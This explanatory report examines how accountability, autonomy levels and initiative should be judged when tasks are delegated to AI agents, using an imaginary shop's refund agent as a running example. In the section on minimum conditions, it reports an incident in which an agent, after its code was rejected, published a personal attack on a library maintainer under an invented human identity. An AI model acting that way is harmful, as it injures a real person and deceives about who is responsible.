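# Delegating initiative to AI agents: how to judge decision scope, oversight and accountability

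## What is delegated to an AI agent, and what does accountability require?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools that connect it to other software, such as a payment system, a mailbox or a web browser. A chatbot can draft a letter of complaint for a person to send or discard, while an agent with access to the mailbox can send the letter, read the reply and submit a claim form. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions. Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "AI agent" for a single system of this kind and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. Much of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms.

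People and organisations now let AI agents work without anyone approving each step. When this work goes wrong, the person who set the task may not know what the agent did, and anyone harmed may not know whom to ask about it.

### How delegation differs from using a tool

Delegation means handing over a task along with the authority to make some of the decisions in it. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, describes the change as one "from using tools to delegating outcomes". Someone using a tool such as a search engine still makes the decisions, coordinates the work and follows it through, whereas an agent may decide when to act, when to seek confirmation and how to balance competing aims.

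Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, borrows the idea of delegation from organisation theory, where a principal short of time or expertise gives someone else discretion within limits and accepts some loss of control. Delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts. It also assigns authority and responsibility, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), and so raises the question of who accounts for the outcome.

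Employees learn much of why things matter in their work from training and colleagues, without anyone having to write it down, and a manager can ask them whether they understand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a principal cannot count on either with an AI agent, and therefore has to specify beforehand the commitments that the agent's work must respect.

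An imaginary shop's refund agent handles 600 complaints a day. It may refund up to €200 a case and €10,000 a day, and it sends larger cases to a manager. At two minutes per complaint, a person would need 20 hours to review one day's complaints, so the shop has an obvious reason not to approve refunds one at a time. In March 2026, *Agentic AI and consumers* listed refund processing among the tasks businesses already did with agents, mostly within tight limits and with frequent escalation to staff.

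Three aspects of the arrangement are easy to confuse. One is initiative, the power to start an action or a new line of work without being asked. The refund agent opens a case only when a customer complains. If the shop let it search the delivery records and refund late parcels before anyone complained, the agent would gain initiative while its spending limits stayed the same.

Those limits are part of the agent's decision scope, which covers the actions it may take and the choices it may make without asking. Tools and permissions determine part of that scope, the action space, which is what the agent is able to do. The €200 ceiling is also an escalation condition, a rule set in advance for when the agent must hand a decision to a person.

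How much people are involved is largely separate from the scope of an agent's decisions. Autonomy is the extent to which the designers have built an agent to work without its user's involvement, and oversight is how people set limits, monitor the agent, intervene and review its work. The manager might follow refunds on a live screen with a stop button or read a sample every Friday, and the agent could settle exactly the same cases either way. Scope and oversight can overlap, because a checkpoint (a point at which the agent must wait for approval) adds oversight and also removes a choice from the agent's scope. Still, Tomašev and colleagues put autonomy and monitoring on separate axes, apart from traits of the task such as its reversibility, meaning how fully someone can undo the effects and how much effort or money that takes. A single level on a scale of autonomy can hide these differences.

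### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Accountability has many definitions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) sorts uses of the word into two groups. Accountability as a virtue is a quality that people praise in an official or a firm, close to fairness or openness, and its standards vary with the role and the period. Accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement through which someone can call an actor to account after the fact. An outsider can check whether a shop has such an arrangement much more easily than whether it is accountable in the sense of virtue.

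Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described how accountability works in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's principal. The process usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the account, and the forum passes judgement.

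The possibility of consequences is an important part of this definition. Bovens argues that without it the actor merely volunteers information, though some scholars would consider reporting and debate sufficient. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone but may still be very effective at getting a wrong put right. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, since a forum may never examine the published information. Control is broader than accountability because it includes measures such as orders and spending limits, which direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify it.

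Suppose a customer returns a €180 coffee machine 45 days after buying it. The shop has recently extended its returns period from 30 days to 60, but nobody updated the agent's instructions. The agent refunds €90, which is what the shop used to pay on late returns. The sum is below €200, so the manager never saw the case. Who has to explain the refund?

Several people contributed to the error. One changed the returns policy without knowing that the agent worked from a copy, and another wrote the original instructions. The software supplier can explain how the model processes instructions, but not why these were out of date. A delegation chain, in which one agent passes work and authority to another, would lengthen the list. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways in which forums deal with it in public bodies. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account,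 start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for everything, or judge each individual by their own contribution. The customer needs only the first, because the shop owes her the explanation. Inside the shop, it is sensible to start with whoever gave the agent this work and these powers, such as the head of customer service, who can then ask the others what they did.

The agent can write an explanation of why it paid €90, which may be useful, but this does not make it the actor in Bovens's sense. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that institutions give the status of accountable actor to those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and bear consequences, and that AI systems lack the capacities this requires. One of the 27 AI professionals whose interviews they analysed compared the case to a dog bite, for which the victim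 sues the owner.

Cranefield and Oren explore a more generous view. They want software agents that can give accounts, demand them from other agents and change their plans after a judgement, and they expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions. This is plausible for the first two of Bovens's stages, but the third depends on the agent having something to lose. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), knowing that her conduct now can affect her future steadies a human scientist before anything has gone wrong, whereas the response to an autonomous system's failure happens around the system. The shop can change the refund agent's later behaviour by retraining it, or switch it off, but this is control rather than accountability. For the prospect of consequences to make anyone more careful, it has to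 reach the people who set the agent's instructions and limits.

### Responsibility, answerability and liability

Cranefield and Oren distinguish two common senses of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to carry out some task, such as keeping the agent's instructions current. Backward-looking responsibility ties a person's behaviour to an outcome that has already occurred. Neither requires a forum to which the person must answer. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves a seat empty between two strangers who later marry. He is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but no one will ever ask him to account for it. Management practice also separates responsibility from accountability. In a RACI chart, a standard planning table, several people may be responsible for doing a piece of work, but exactly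 one is accountable, with the authority to say yes or no.

Answerability is the duty to give reasons for an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish it from blame by the ways a person can answer. She may justify what happened by showing that it was not wrong, or excuse it by granting that it was wrong but showing that she could not reasonably have prevented it. Blame applies only if she can do neither. So the head of customer service owes an answer about the €90 even if she had set up a sensible procedure for updating the agent and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. The customer is still owed an answer even if the shop cannot work out how the agent arrived at the figure. Accountability includes answerability, along with a forum's judgement and any consequences of that judgement. Whether anyone can fairly be blamed for an agent's conduct, or whether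 there is a "responsibility gap", is a separate dispute.

Legal liability concerns who must pay or be penalised. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells British businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. One of the guidance's examples is a refund agent that overlooks an extended returns policy. Either liability or accountability can exist without the other. The shop could pay the missing €90, and even a fine, without anybody finding out why the agent got the sum wrong. An ombudsman could get a full explanation but have no power to make the shop pay.

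### Five minimum conditions

Bovens wrote about European institutions, in which officials take decisions or pass them to other officials. Maintaining the accountability relation when an AI agent takes the decision requires at least five things: a named person or body, a known grant of authority, a record from which someone can reconstruct the decision, power to intervene, and a route to redress. The first three follow fairly directly from his definition, which requires an actor, a standard against which to justify conduct, and material for the forum's questions. The last two go beyond that definition and need a separate argument.

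Accountability requires an identifiable person or organization to answer for what an agent does. Nguyen and colleagues examine an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, submitted code to matplotlib, a prominent Python library. After the code was rejected, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. It used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the agent was the only actor anyone could point to. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability in such a configuration, but that changing the configuration may make it possible. Attaching a known operator to every agent would be one such change. Outsiders need only the name of a company, but within the company a specific person must be named, or responsibility will again be spread across too many people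 to hold anyone accountable.

The forum judges the conduct against the grant of authority. The €90 refund may have been the agent's mistake, or the agent may have correctly followed an outdated rule, and the forum can tell which only from the instructions in force that day. If nobody wrote the grant down, the shop can always claim afterwards that the agent exceeded it. Mateescu adds that authority cannot legitimately arise from passive use of a product or a click on general terms, and that the principal must be able to change or withdraw it.

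A record lets the forum test the account it receives. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute because, as Shi and DiFranzo warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the system that acted may also generate the justification. A useful record of the refund would hold the complaint, the purchase date, the version of the returns policy that the agent applied, and the payment. A log only provides evidence, and the procedure that uses it has to exist separately. Shi and DiFranzo looked at 63 public research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Traces of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6, means of recovery in 2 and a way to contest an action in 1. These figures suggest that builders describe logging far more readily than anything that would let a person act on the log. They do not show how many deployed agents lack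 these controls, because Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail and could count only what those sources disclose.

Bovens's definition concerns past conduct and does not include the power to intervene. The duty to justify is a reason to require that power, because a person can justify only what she could have arranged differently and can merely report the rest. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for a post whose holder is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. The shop would create such a post if it made the manager who receives the large cases accountable for all refunds but gave him no way to change the agent's instructions or stop it. He does not have to approve every payment. Baum and colleagues base answerability on an earlier chance to take precautions against a type of harm, and someone who can rewrite the instructions,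 lower the limits or halt the agent has that chance. However, Shi and DiFranzo observe that consent recorded after an irreversible step comes too late.

Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation overlap with these five, but do not require a named person to be answerable. They also include preserving people's practical ability to supervise and judge, which the five do not. That ability affects intervention, because a manager who has not assessed a complaint himself for two years may have the power to overrule the agent but no longer know when to use it.

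Redress is necessary because consequences for the actor may do nothing for the person harmed. The regulator could fine the shop and the customer would still be €90 short. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy from work on public services: correcting the error, compensating for the harm, sanctioning those responsible, and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. The customer needs a case number and a person who can reopen the case and pay the difference. The shop also needs her complaint, because no one reads most of its 600 cases a day and she may be the first to notice that the agent is using the old policy. Since the policy changed, every customer who returned something between day 31 and day 60 has probably received too little, and the shop can use the record to find them.

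## How are levels of agent autonomy defined, and what do they leave out?

Engineers graded automation decades before AI agents existed, using numbered scales that order systems by how much of a job people leave to the machine. Scales for AI agents usually have four to six levels, and governance frameworks now use them to help assess an agent's risk and decide how closely someone should check it.

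### Earlier scales of automation

The best-known early scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. One level higher, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the human. The scale mainly describes who has the final say, and it treats a job as a single decision.

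Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a €350 complaint, the imaginary shop's refund agent collects the order record and works out what the returns policy allows, but a manager decides whether to pay. For a €150 complaint, the agent performs all four functions itself. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge automation first by its effect on human performance, and only then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it.

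Car makers and regulators use a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers that runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, full automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted it for AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. In their version, as reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system with restricted autonomy can do a single automated task, one with partial autonomy can do a range of them, and one with full autonomy can do all tasks without oversight. The lower levels are defined by how many tasks a system can do, while the top level is also defined by the absence of oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine this scale with ratings of an agent's efficacy (how far it can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality, and call the result an "agentic profile".

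### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's involvement, with a different role for the user at each level. Several later frameworks build on this scale. To show how the levels differ, the paper keeps everything else constant. The agent always has the same model, the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and the same computer, shared with the user. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

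At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it herself. The agent may suggest search queries when she opens a search engine, and it will summarise a report if she asks, but it takes no action without her request or approval. She also makes the judgements, such as which data sources are more reliable.

A level 2 user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The agent then reads and summarises reports while she forms hypotheses and analyses the data, and both add their findings to a shared document. If the agent invents references or gets stuck repeating a search, she can take over its part at any time.

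At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks her for expertise and preferences, such as which areas of the literature to explore further. She may be unable to take over or edit the plan herself, but she can pause the agent, comment on its work and request changes. If she wants to see the research questions before any data analysis begins, she tells the agent and it produces a new plan.

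The level 4 user is an approver. Before the work starts, she can specify which actions need her consent, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows her its plan only to inform her, chooses the datasets itself, and contacts her when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. A level 3 agent might ask what format she wants for the final report, whereas a level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and waits for her to confirm or reject it.

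At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent plans, acts and works around obstacles until it delivers a finished report with code and charts. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch, but cannot steer it. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They consider careful development defensible where the agent works in a closed environment, or where a user's interventions would make the result worse.

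Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) reduces the roles to four in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), leaving out the consultant. It also makes autonomy depend on the agent's instructions, since an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one that may use its own judgement.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. *Defining AI Agents* describes an earlier scale, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, on which systems reach higher levels of autonomy as AI progresses. On Feng and colleagues' account, developers can hold a very capable agent at a low level by making it consult the user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Their research example supports this, since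 one agent with one set of tools could plausibly work at any of the five levels. The choice matters for accountability because a forum can ask whoever made it to justify it.

Existing products mostly fit this view, although someone other than the developer often makes the choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers but no independent tests. It found that a single product could span several levels. Ordinary chat might be at level 1, and the same product's "deep research" mode somewhere between levels 3 and 5. On business platforms, a company's staff configure an agent by hand, often with AI assistance at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent then runs at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can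 set up background workflows that run without it. A level therefore describes a particular configuration of a product, and a business that turns off approvals raises its level.

An agent's level also does not guarantee that it has the controls needed at that level. Feng and colleagues list an emergency off switch as essential at level 5. Staufer and colleagues placed deployed Breeze agents at that level but found no documented way to stop them. The same was true of three other products, including IBM's watsonx. These products may have stop controls that the public documents omit, but a customer choosing between them could not tell.

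### Certifying and measuring a level

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. The developer would have to renew it if the agent was given a new tool or a new environment.

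Autonomy certificates could help evaluators decide what to test, such as long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and how agents ask for help at levels 2 and 3. They could also help someone assembling a team of agents avoid using only level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

The issuer would need a way to measure autonomy. Ordinary benchmarks mostly measure capability, because they record how many tasks an agent completes. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which testers set a pass mark and first run the agent without help. If it reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, answers its requests for approval, as at level 4. If the agent still falls short, the user gives advice in the next round, as at level 3. The help increases until the agent passes, and the help it needed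 determines its level. Testing a level 1 agent this way takes five rounds, so testers may save effort by starting at the level they expect.

This procedure fits poorly with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. Suppose a developer builds a bad refund agent and lets it run with nobody involved. It fails the first round, passes once a person gives it advice, and is rated level 3, although nobody advises it in actual use. The rating also depends on the pass mark: an agent that settles 90% of cases correctly by itself is at level 5 if the mark is 85%, but at a lower level if the mark is 95%. The test measures how much help an agent needs to reach a given standard, which a buyer would want to know, but this is different from how much human involvement the designers built in.

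In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess how much autonomy an agent is designed to have by reading its code, without running it. They examined the code that passes messages between the language model, its tools and the user, and rated it as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two concern impact (the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in), and three concern oversight (how the code organises the agents' interactions, how it involves people, and what someone can observe of the work). Some of this is easy to find in the code. In AutoGen, the open-source framework they studied, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

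Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. They gave eight the highest rating for actions, because these could run arbitrary code, and gave seven the highest rating for never consulting the user. Agreement between the raters was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that the standard settings do not reveal. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, since they are the attribute closest to an agent's decision scope. Cihon and colleagues also could not say whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. The answer may depend on which actions require approval.

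Feng and colleagues regard code inspection as a useful first step, but one that cannot capture how users and agents interact. An inspector could find the €200 limit in the refund agent's code but could not tell whether the manager reads the cases he approves. More recent tools look for specific properties instead of assigning an overall level. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists programs that check an agent's privileges, the effects of its tools or its use of sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), and adds a check for loops in which an agent could repeat a costly action without an effective limit.

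### What a single level leaves out

An agent's level of autonomy may be a poor guide to what it can do. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background and does large numbers of calculations without supervision, so it has high autonomy, but it can do very little. They treat autonomy as separate from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends on the available tools. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency than the calculator agent but less autonomy.

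The same thing can happen within one deployment. If the shop raised the refund agent's limit from €200 to €2,000 a case, the manager would still approve anything above it. His role and the autonomy level would stay the same, although the agent could now pay out ten times as much per case without asking.

It can also be unclear whose involvement the level describes. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the shop, that user is the customer, but the manager gives approval. Their definition also allows the user to be another AI agent, so an agent could operate at level 4 without any human approving anything.

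These omissions matter more when people treat the level as a measure of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) counts levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. On this component alone, the calculator agent is high risk and an agent that transfers millions with its user's approval is medium risk. The framework compensates by scoring twelve other dimensions from 1 to 3 and averaging them, and it also uses the highest single score in the final rating. Averaging ranked levels is itself questionable. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which rates self-directed behaviour on seven dimensions, acknowledges that its averages assume, without an established basis, equal gaps between levels and equal weight for every dimension.

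In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that governance should start from three continuous dimensions: decision authority (who ultimately decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (how responsibility is distributed). For example, a bank's algorithm that monitors payments around the clock and flags possible fraud for staff to review has high process autonomy but limited decision authority. If the bank lets it decline payments automatically, its authority increases considerably, and it needs stronger safeguards.

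Their dimensions are also meant to capture changes in practice. A hospital might introduce a diagnostic system as an adviser, and its doctors might come to trust it so much that they rarely overrule it. The system would then in effect be making the decisions, even though its design, and any level based on that design, had not changed. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override such a system. The shop could likewise track how often the manager overrides the agent, since the manager may be an approver in name but accept everything it recommends.

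This approach would still have categories, but people would define them by adjustable thresholds on the dimensions. Engin and Hand compare this to body mass index, which combines height and weight into one number, with thresholds of 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese". The main difficulty is measurement, which Engin and Hand acknowledge remains unsolved. Authority has no unit comparable to the kilogram. Accountability may be the least suitable of the three dimensions for a continuous scale, because two organisations can distribute responsibility differently without either having more of it.

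In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) agree that autonomy and agency are distinct, but argue that organisations in regulated fields cannot set them independently. When an agent works with less human involvement, people have fewer opportunities to correct its errors, so the organisation must limit the agent to actions it can perform reliably. Legal requirements strengthen this connection by reserving certain decisions for people and restricting the data an agent can use.

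Safin and Balta therefore add a five-level scale of agency. Agents at the lowest level can only reason about the text they receive. The next three levels add safe internal tools, then access to external sources, then the ability to make easily reversible changes. Agents at the top level can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can have high autonomy because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that updates such records is suitable if a human triggers each step. They consider the combination of high autonomy and high agency the most valuable in theory and the hardest to deploy at present.

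This objection is compatible with most of what Feng and colleagues claim, but it limits the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. A designer can still change an agent's autonomy while keeping its tools the same, even if some of the resulting combinations would be irresponsible or illegal. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each to the right department. The designers first considered having an expert approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, they dropped this checkpoint, and the agent now refers only the cases in which it has low confidence. Better performance gave them a good reason to raise the agent's level of autonomy, though it did not force them to. Safin and Balta's curves of equally workable combinations are qualitative sketches, so how much autonomy is acceptable for a given degree of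 agency remains a matter of judgement.

Their second scale also leaves out spending limits. The refund agent makes payments, so it is at the highest level of agency whether its limit is €200 or €2,000. Neither scale can replace a description of what the agent may do and how much it may spend.

### The case for keeping levels

Despite these problems, regulators and managers need categories they can act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that without gradations they might apply the same standards to an agent that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently, which would either burden the first unnecessarily or leave the second with too little oversight. Engin and Hand also want to keep categories as anchors for regulation, and warn that changing them too often creates its own uncertainty. Levels are also easy to communicate. A manager who is told that he approves refunds above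 €200 knows roughly what his job is, which he would not learn from a position on three continuous dimensions. A certificate likewise needs a definite claim that an outsider can check.

These benefits depend on people using the levels in the same way, but the scales already differ. At level 5 on Safin and Balta's autonomy scale, a human monitors the agent and can intervene, whereas at Feng and colleagues' level 5 the human can only switch the agent off. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, numbers its levels from 0 to 4, with level 4 covering agents that deploy software unattended. A certificate stating an agent's level would at least have to name the scale.

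*Soei* also proposes granting levels for one class of task at a time instead of giving the whole agent a single rating. The agent would earn a level by meeting specified standards of evidence, and would automatically lose it if later tests or results from real use fell below the standard, perhaps after a model upgrade. The shop could, for example, let the agent settle complaints about late parcels without approval but require approval for those about damaged goods. It would still have to state the spending limits separately.

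Even if each class of task had its own level, the levels would not specify who starts the work. In all five versions of the research example, the user makes a request first. But the level 1 agent can offer search queries without being asked, and Staufer and colleagues found business agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes.

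## Who may start an action, the person or the agent?

Permission to start an action is separate from the power to carry it out, and it comes in degrees. An agent with the least permission only answers requests. With more, it may also offer suggestions that a person can ignore, or start a subtask within a request, as when the refund agent asks the courier for proof of delivery while handling a complaint. With the most, it may begin work that nobody asked for, such as refunding the customer's neighbour, who has not complained but whose parcel was on the same late van.

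Ferreira (2026) distinguishes commanded from "proactive" behaviour in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory of agents that act unasked. An instruction counts as a command only if it comes from someone with authority over the agent and tells it to act now. A standing rule such as "refund late parcels" authorises an action without commanding it. If a principal says "send the report" and the agent also points out a clash in her diary, sending the report is commanded and pointing out the clash is proactive. A thermostat's behaviour is neither, because its setting fixes in advance whether and when it switches on. The business agents that Staufer and colleagues found starting work when an email arrives may resemble a thermostat in how they start, even if they exercise a lot of judgement afterwards.

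### From direct control to mixed initiative

Interface researchers argued about initiative long before language models. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, took opposite sides in two public debates. Pattie Maes, who ran a software agents group at MIT, thought people would have to delegate because they would face more information and more tasks than they could manage. Her group had built Letizia, which read ahead from the web page a person was viewing and pointed out linked pages that might interest that person. It had also built Kasbah, a marketplace where a person could tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. Letizia acted without being asked but could do little more than suggest pages, while a Kasbah agent could negotiate a sale, but only after its owner had told it to sell.

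Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, preferred "direct manipulation", in which people see their options on the screen, act by pointing, and get immediate, reversible results. One of his displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and days spent waiting for a treatment decision. It showed unexpected lines, which turned out to represent groups arrested for drugs on the same day, and he doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. His main concern was responsibility. He thought people would take responsibility for what they did with a system they could predict and control, but that talk of autonomous agents made the computer sound responsible instead. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for software they had delegated tasks to, and did not see why agents made this harder than other software did.

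The two ended with fairly similar positions. Maes agreed that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms beneath a predictable interface. But Maes said she had chosen tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. This left open how sure an agent should be before it takes an action that could do more harm.

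Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) combined the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. His twelve principles include timing help to suit the user's attention, making it easy to dismiss, and doing less, but correctly, when the software is unsure. He illustrated them with LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted to schedule something, or opened her calendar with a draft appointment for her to correct and save. If it could not work out the day, it showed her the likely week.

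### How sure an agent should be before acting unasked

Horvitz's rule compares four outcomes: the software acts or does nothing, and the person either wants the action or does not. Let *g* be what she gains from an action she wants, and *c* what an unwanted one costs her, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that she wants it, acting has an expected gain of *p* × *g* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*. The software should act only if

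*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Adding *p* × *c* to both sides gives *p* × (*c* + *g*) > *c*, and so

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

If a wrong action does 9 units of harm and a right one brings 1 unit of benefit, the agent should act only when the probability of being right is above 0.9. At that threshold, ten actions bring on average nine gains of 1 and one loss of 9, which cancel out. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that inaction does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it.

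The software can also ask first. Suppose a question costs the user *k* in interruption, she answers correctly, and the software acts only if she agrees. Asking is then worth *p* × *g* − *k*. It beats doing nothing when *p* is above *k*/*g*, and acting without asking beats it when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*c*. With *c* = 9 and *g* = 1, the choice changes as follows:

| Cost of asking | Do nothing if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Act if *p* is above |
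|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | no range left | 0.9 |

Horvitz lets how much a question burdens the user depend on whether they want the service. This shifts the two thresholds but usually leaves the same three zones. Users of LookOut could set both thresholds themselves.

Now suppose the shop lets its refund agent search the delivery records and pay €45 for each late parcel before the customer complains. A refund that is due gains the shop €5 in goodwill and saved handling, and one that is not due loses it €45. If the agent doesn't ask anyone, it should again pay only when *p*, the probability that the refund is due, is above 0.9. Asking the manager takes two minutes of his time, worth perhaps €1, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.98. That works for a few parcels a day. If 300 a day fell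 within that range, the manager would need ten hours to answer, and each question would cost more because he would have to put other work aside. Once a question costs more than €4.50, the agent should stop asking and use the 0.9 threshold.

Asking the customer would take less work, but someone who has just been offered €45 has a reason to say her parcel was late. In LookOut, the person who answers the question is also the one who gains or loses by the answer, whereas in the shop these are different people.

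The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If only 80% of the parcels the agent rates at 0.9 were really late, every hundred refunds on those parcels would gain the shop €400 and lose it €900.

### Recent work on proactive agents

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025) reviewed 90 mixed-initiative systems for exploring data visually and found that their software agents had low autonomy. Agents built on language models can carry out long tasks, so a bad decision to start one can have larger effects.

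Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should step in, because it may be confident while working from an incomplete description of the task. The refund agent might be 99% sure that a parcel missed its promised date without knowing that the shop had changed the dates because of a strike. They propose regulating initiative along two axes. Commitment is how far an agent intervenes, uses resources or changes the world without a request. Epistemic legitimacy is whether the agent's understanding of the situation justifies the intervention. An agent with a weak understanding may still explore and ask questions, but its actions should be reversible.

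Kaur and colleagues draw partly on studies of employees, which describe a job as a core of prescribed duties surrounded by an area of discretion. Initiative is welcome within that area because people can correct mistakes there, but going beyond it is overreach. Employees learn these limits from colleagues' reactions and shared norms, which Kaur and colleagues think agents lack.

The commitment axis fits easily into Horvitz's rule because an irreversible mistake has a larger *c*. Legitimacy is harder to use because an agent that does not know what its task description omits has little basis for estimating how much is missing. Kaur and colleagues list how to represent legitimacy as an open question. For now, a principal can limit commitment much more easily than she can check legitimacy.

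Horvitz's rule concerns one offer of help at a time, whereas Ferreira considers an agent that holds standing commitments over a long period. Each time the agent reviews its situation, it estimates how ready each commitment is for action and compares that estimate with a threshold. Urgency and the harm of waiting lower the threshold, while risk, uncertainty and the disruption of interrupting someone raise it. If several commitments exceed the threshold, the agent takes the most pressing one and chooses among the permitted responses, which include asking, waiting and doing nothing. If several responses would be adequate, it should prefer the one that changes and uses the least, and Ferreira counts doing more than the task warrants as a loss. He acknowledges that anyone who can make a message look urgent can lower the threshold.

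Ferreira also proposes a way to score systems. An evaluator gives each element of the theory 1 if the system has it explicitly, ½ if it has it partially and 0 if it lacks it, then averages the scores within groups. Nine elements form a baseline for all agents, and five more, such as an explicit mandate, concern delegation. Ferreira rates mixed-initiative interaction at 61% on the baseline and 0% on delegation, because a user who adjusts a threshold tunes a service without granting it a task. A tool-using coding agent gets 56% on the baseline and 70% on delegation.

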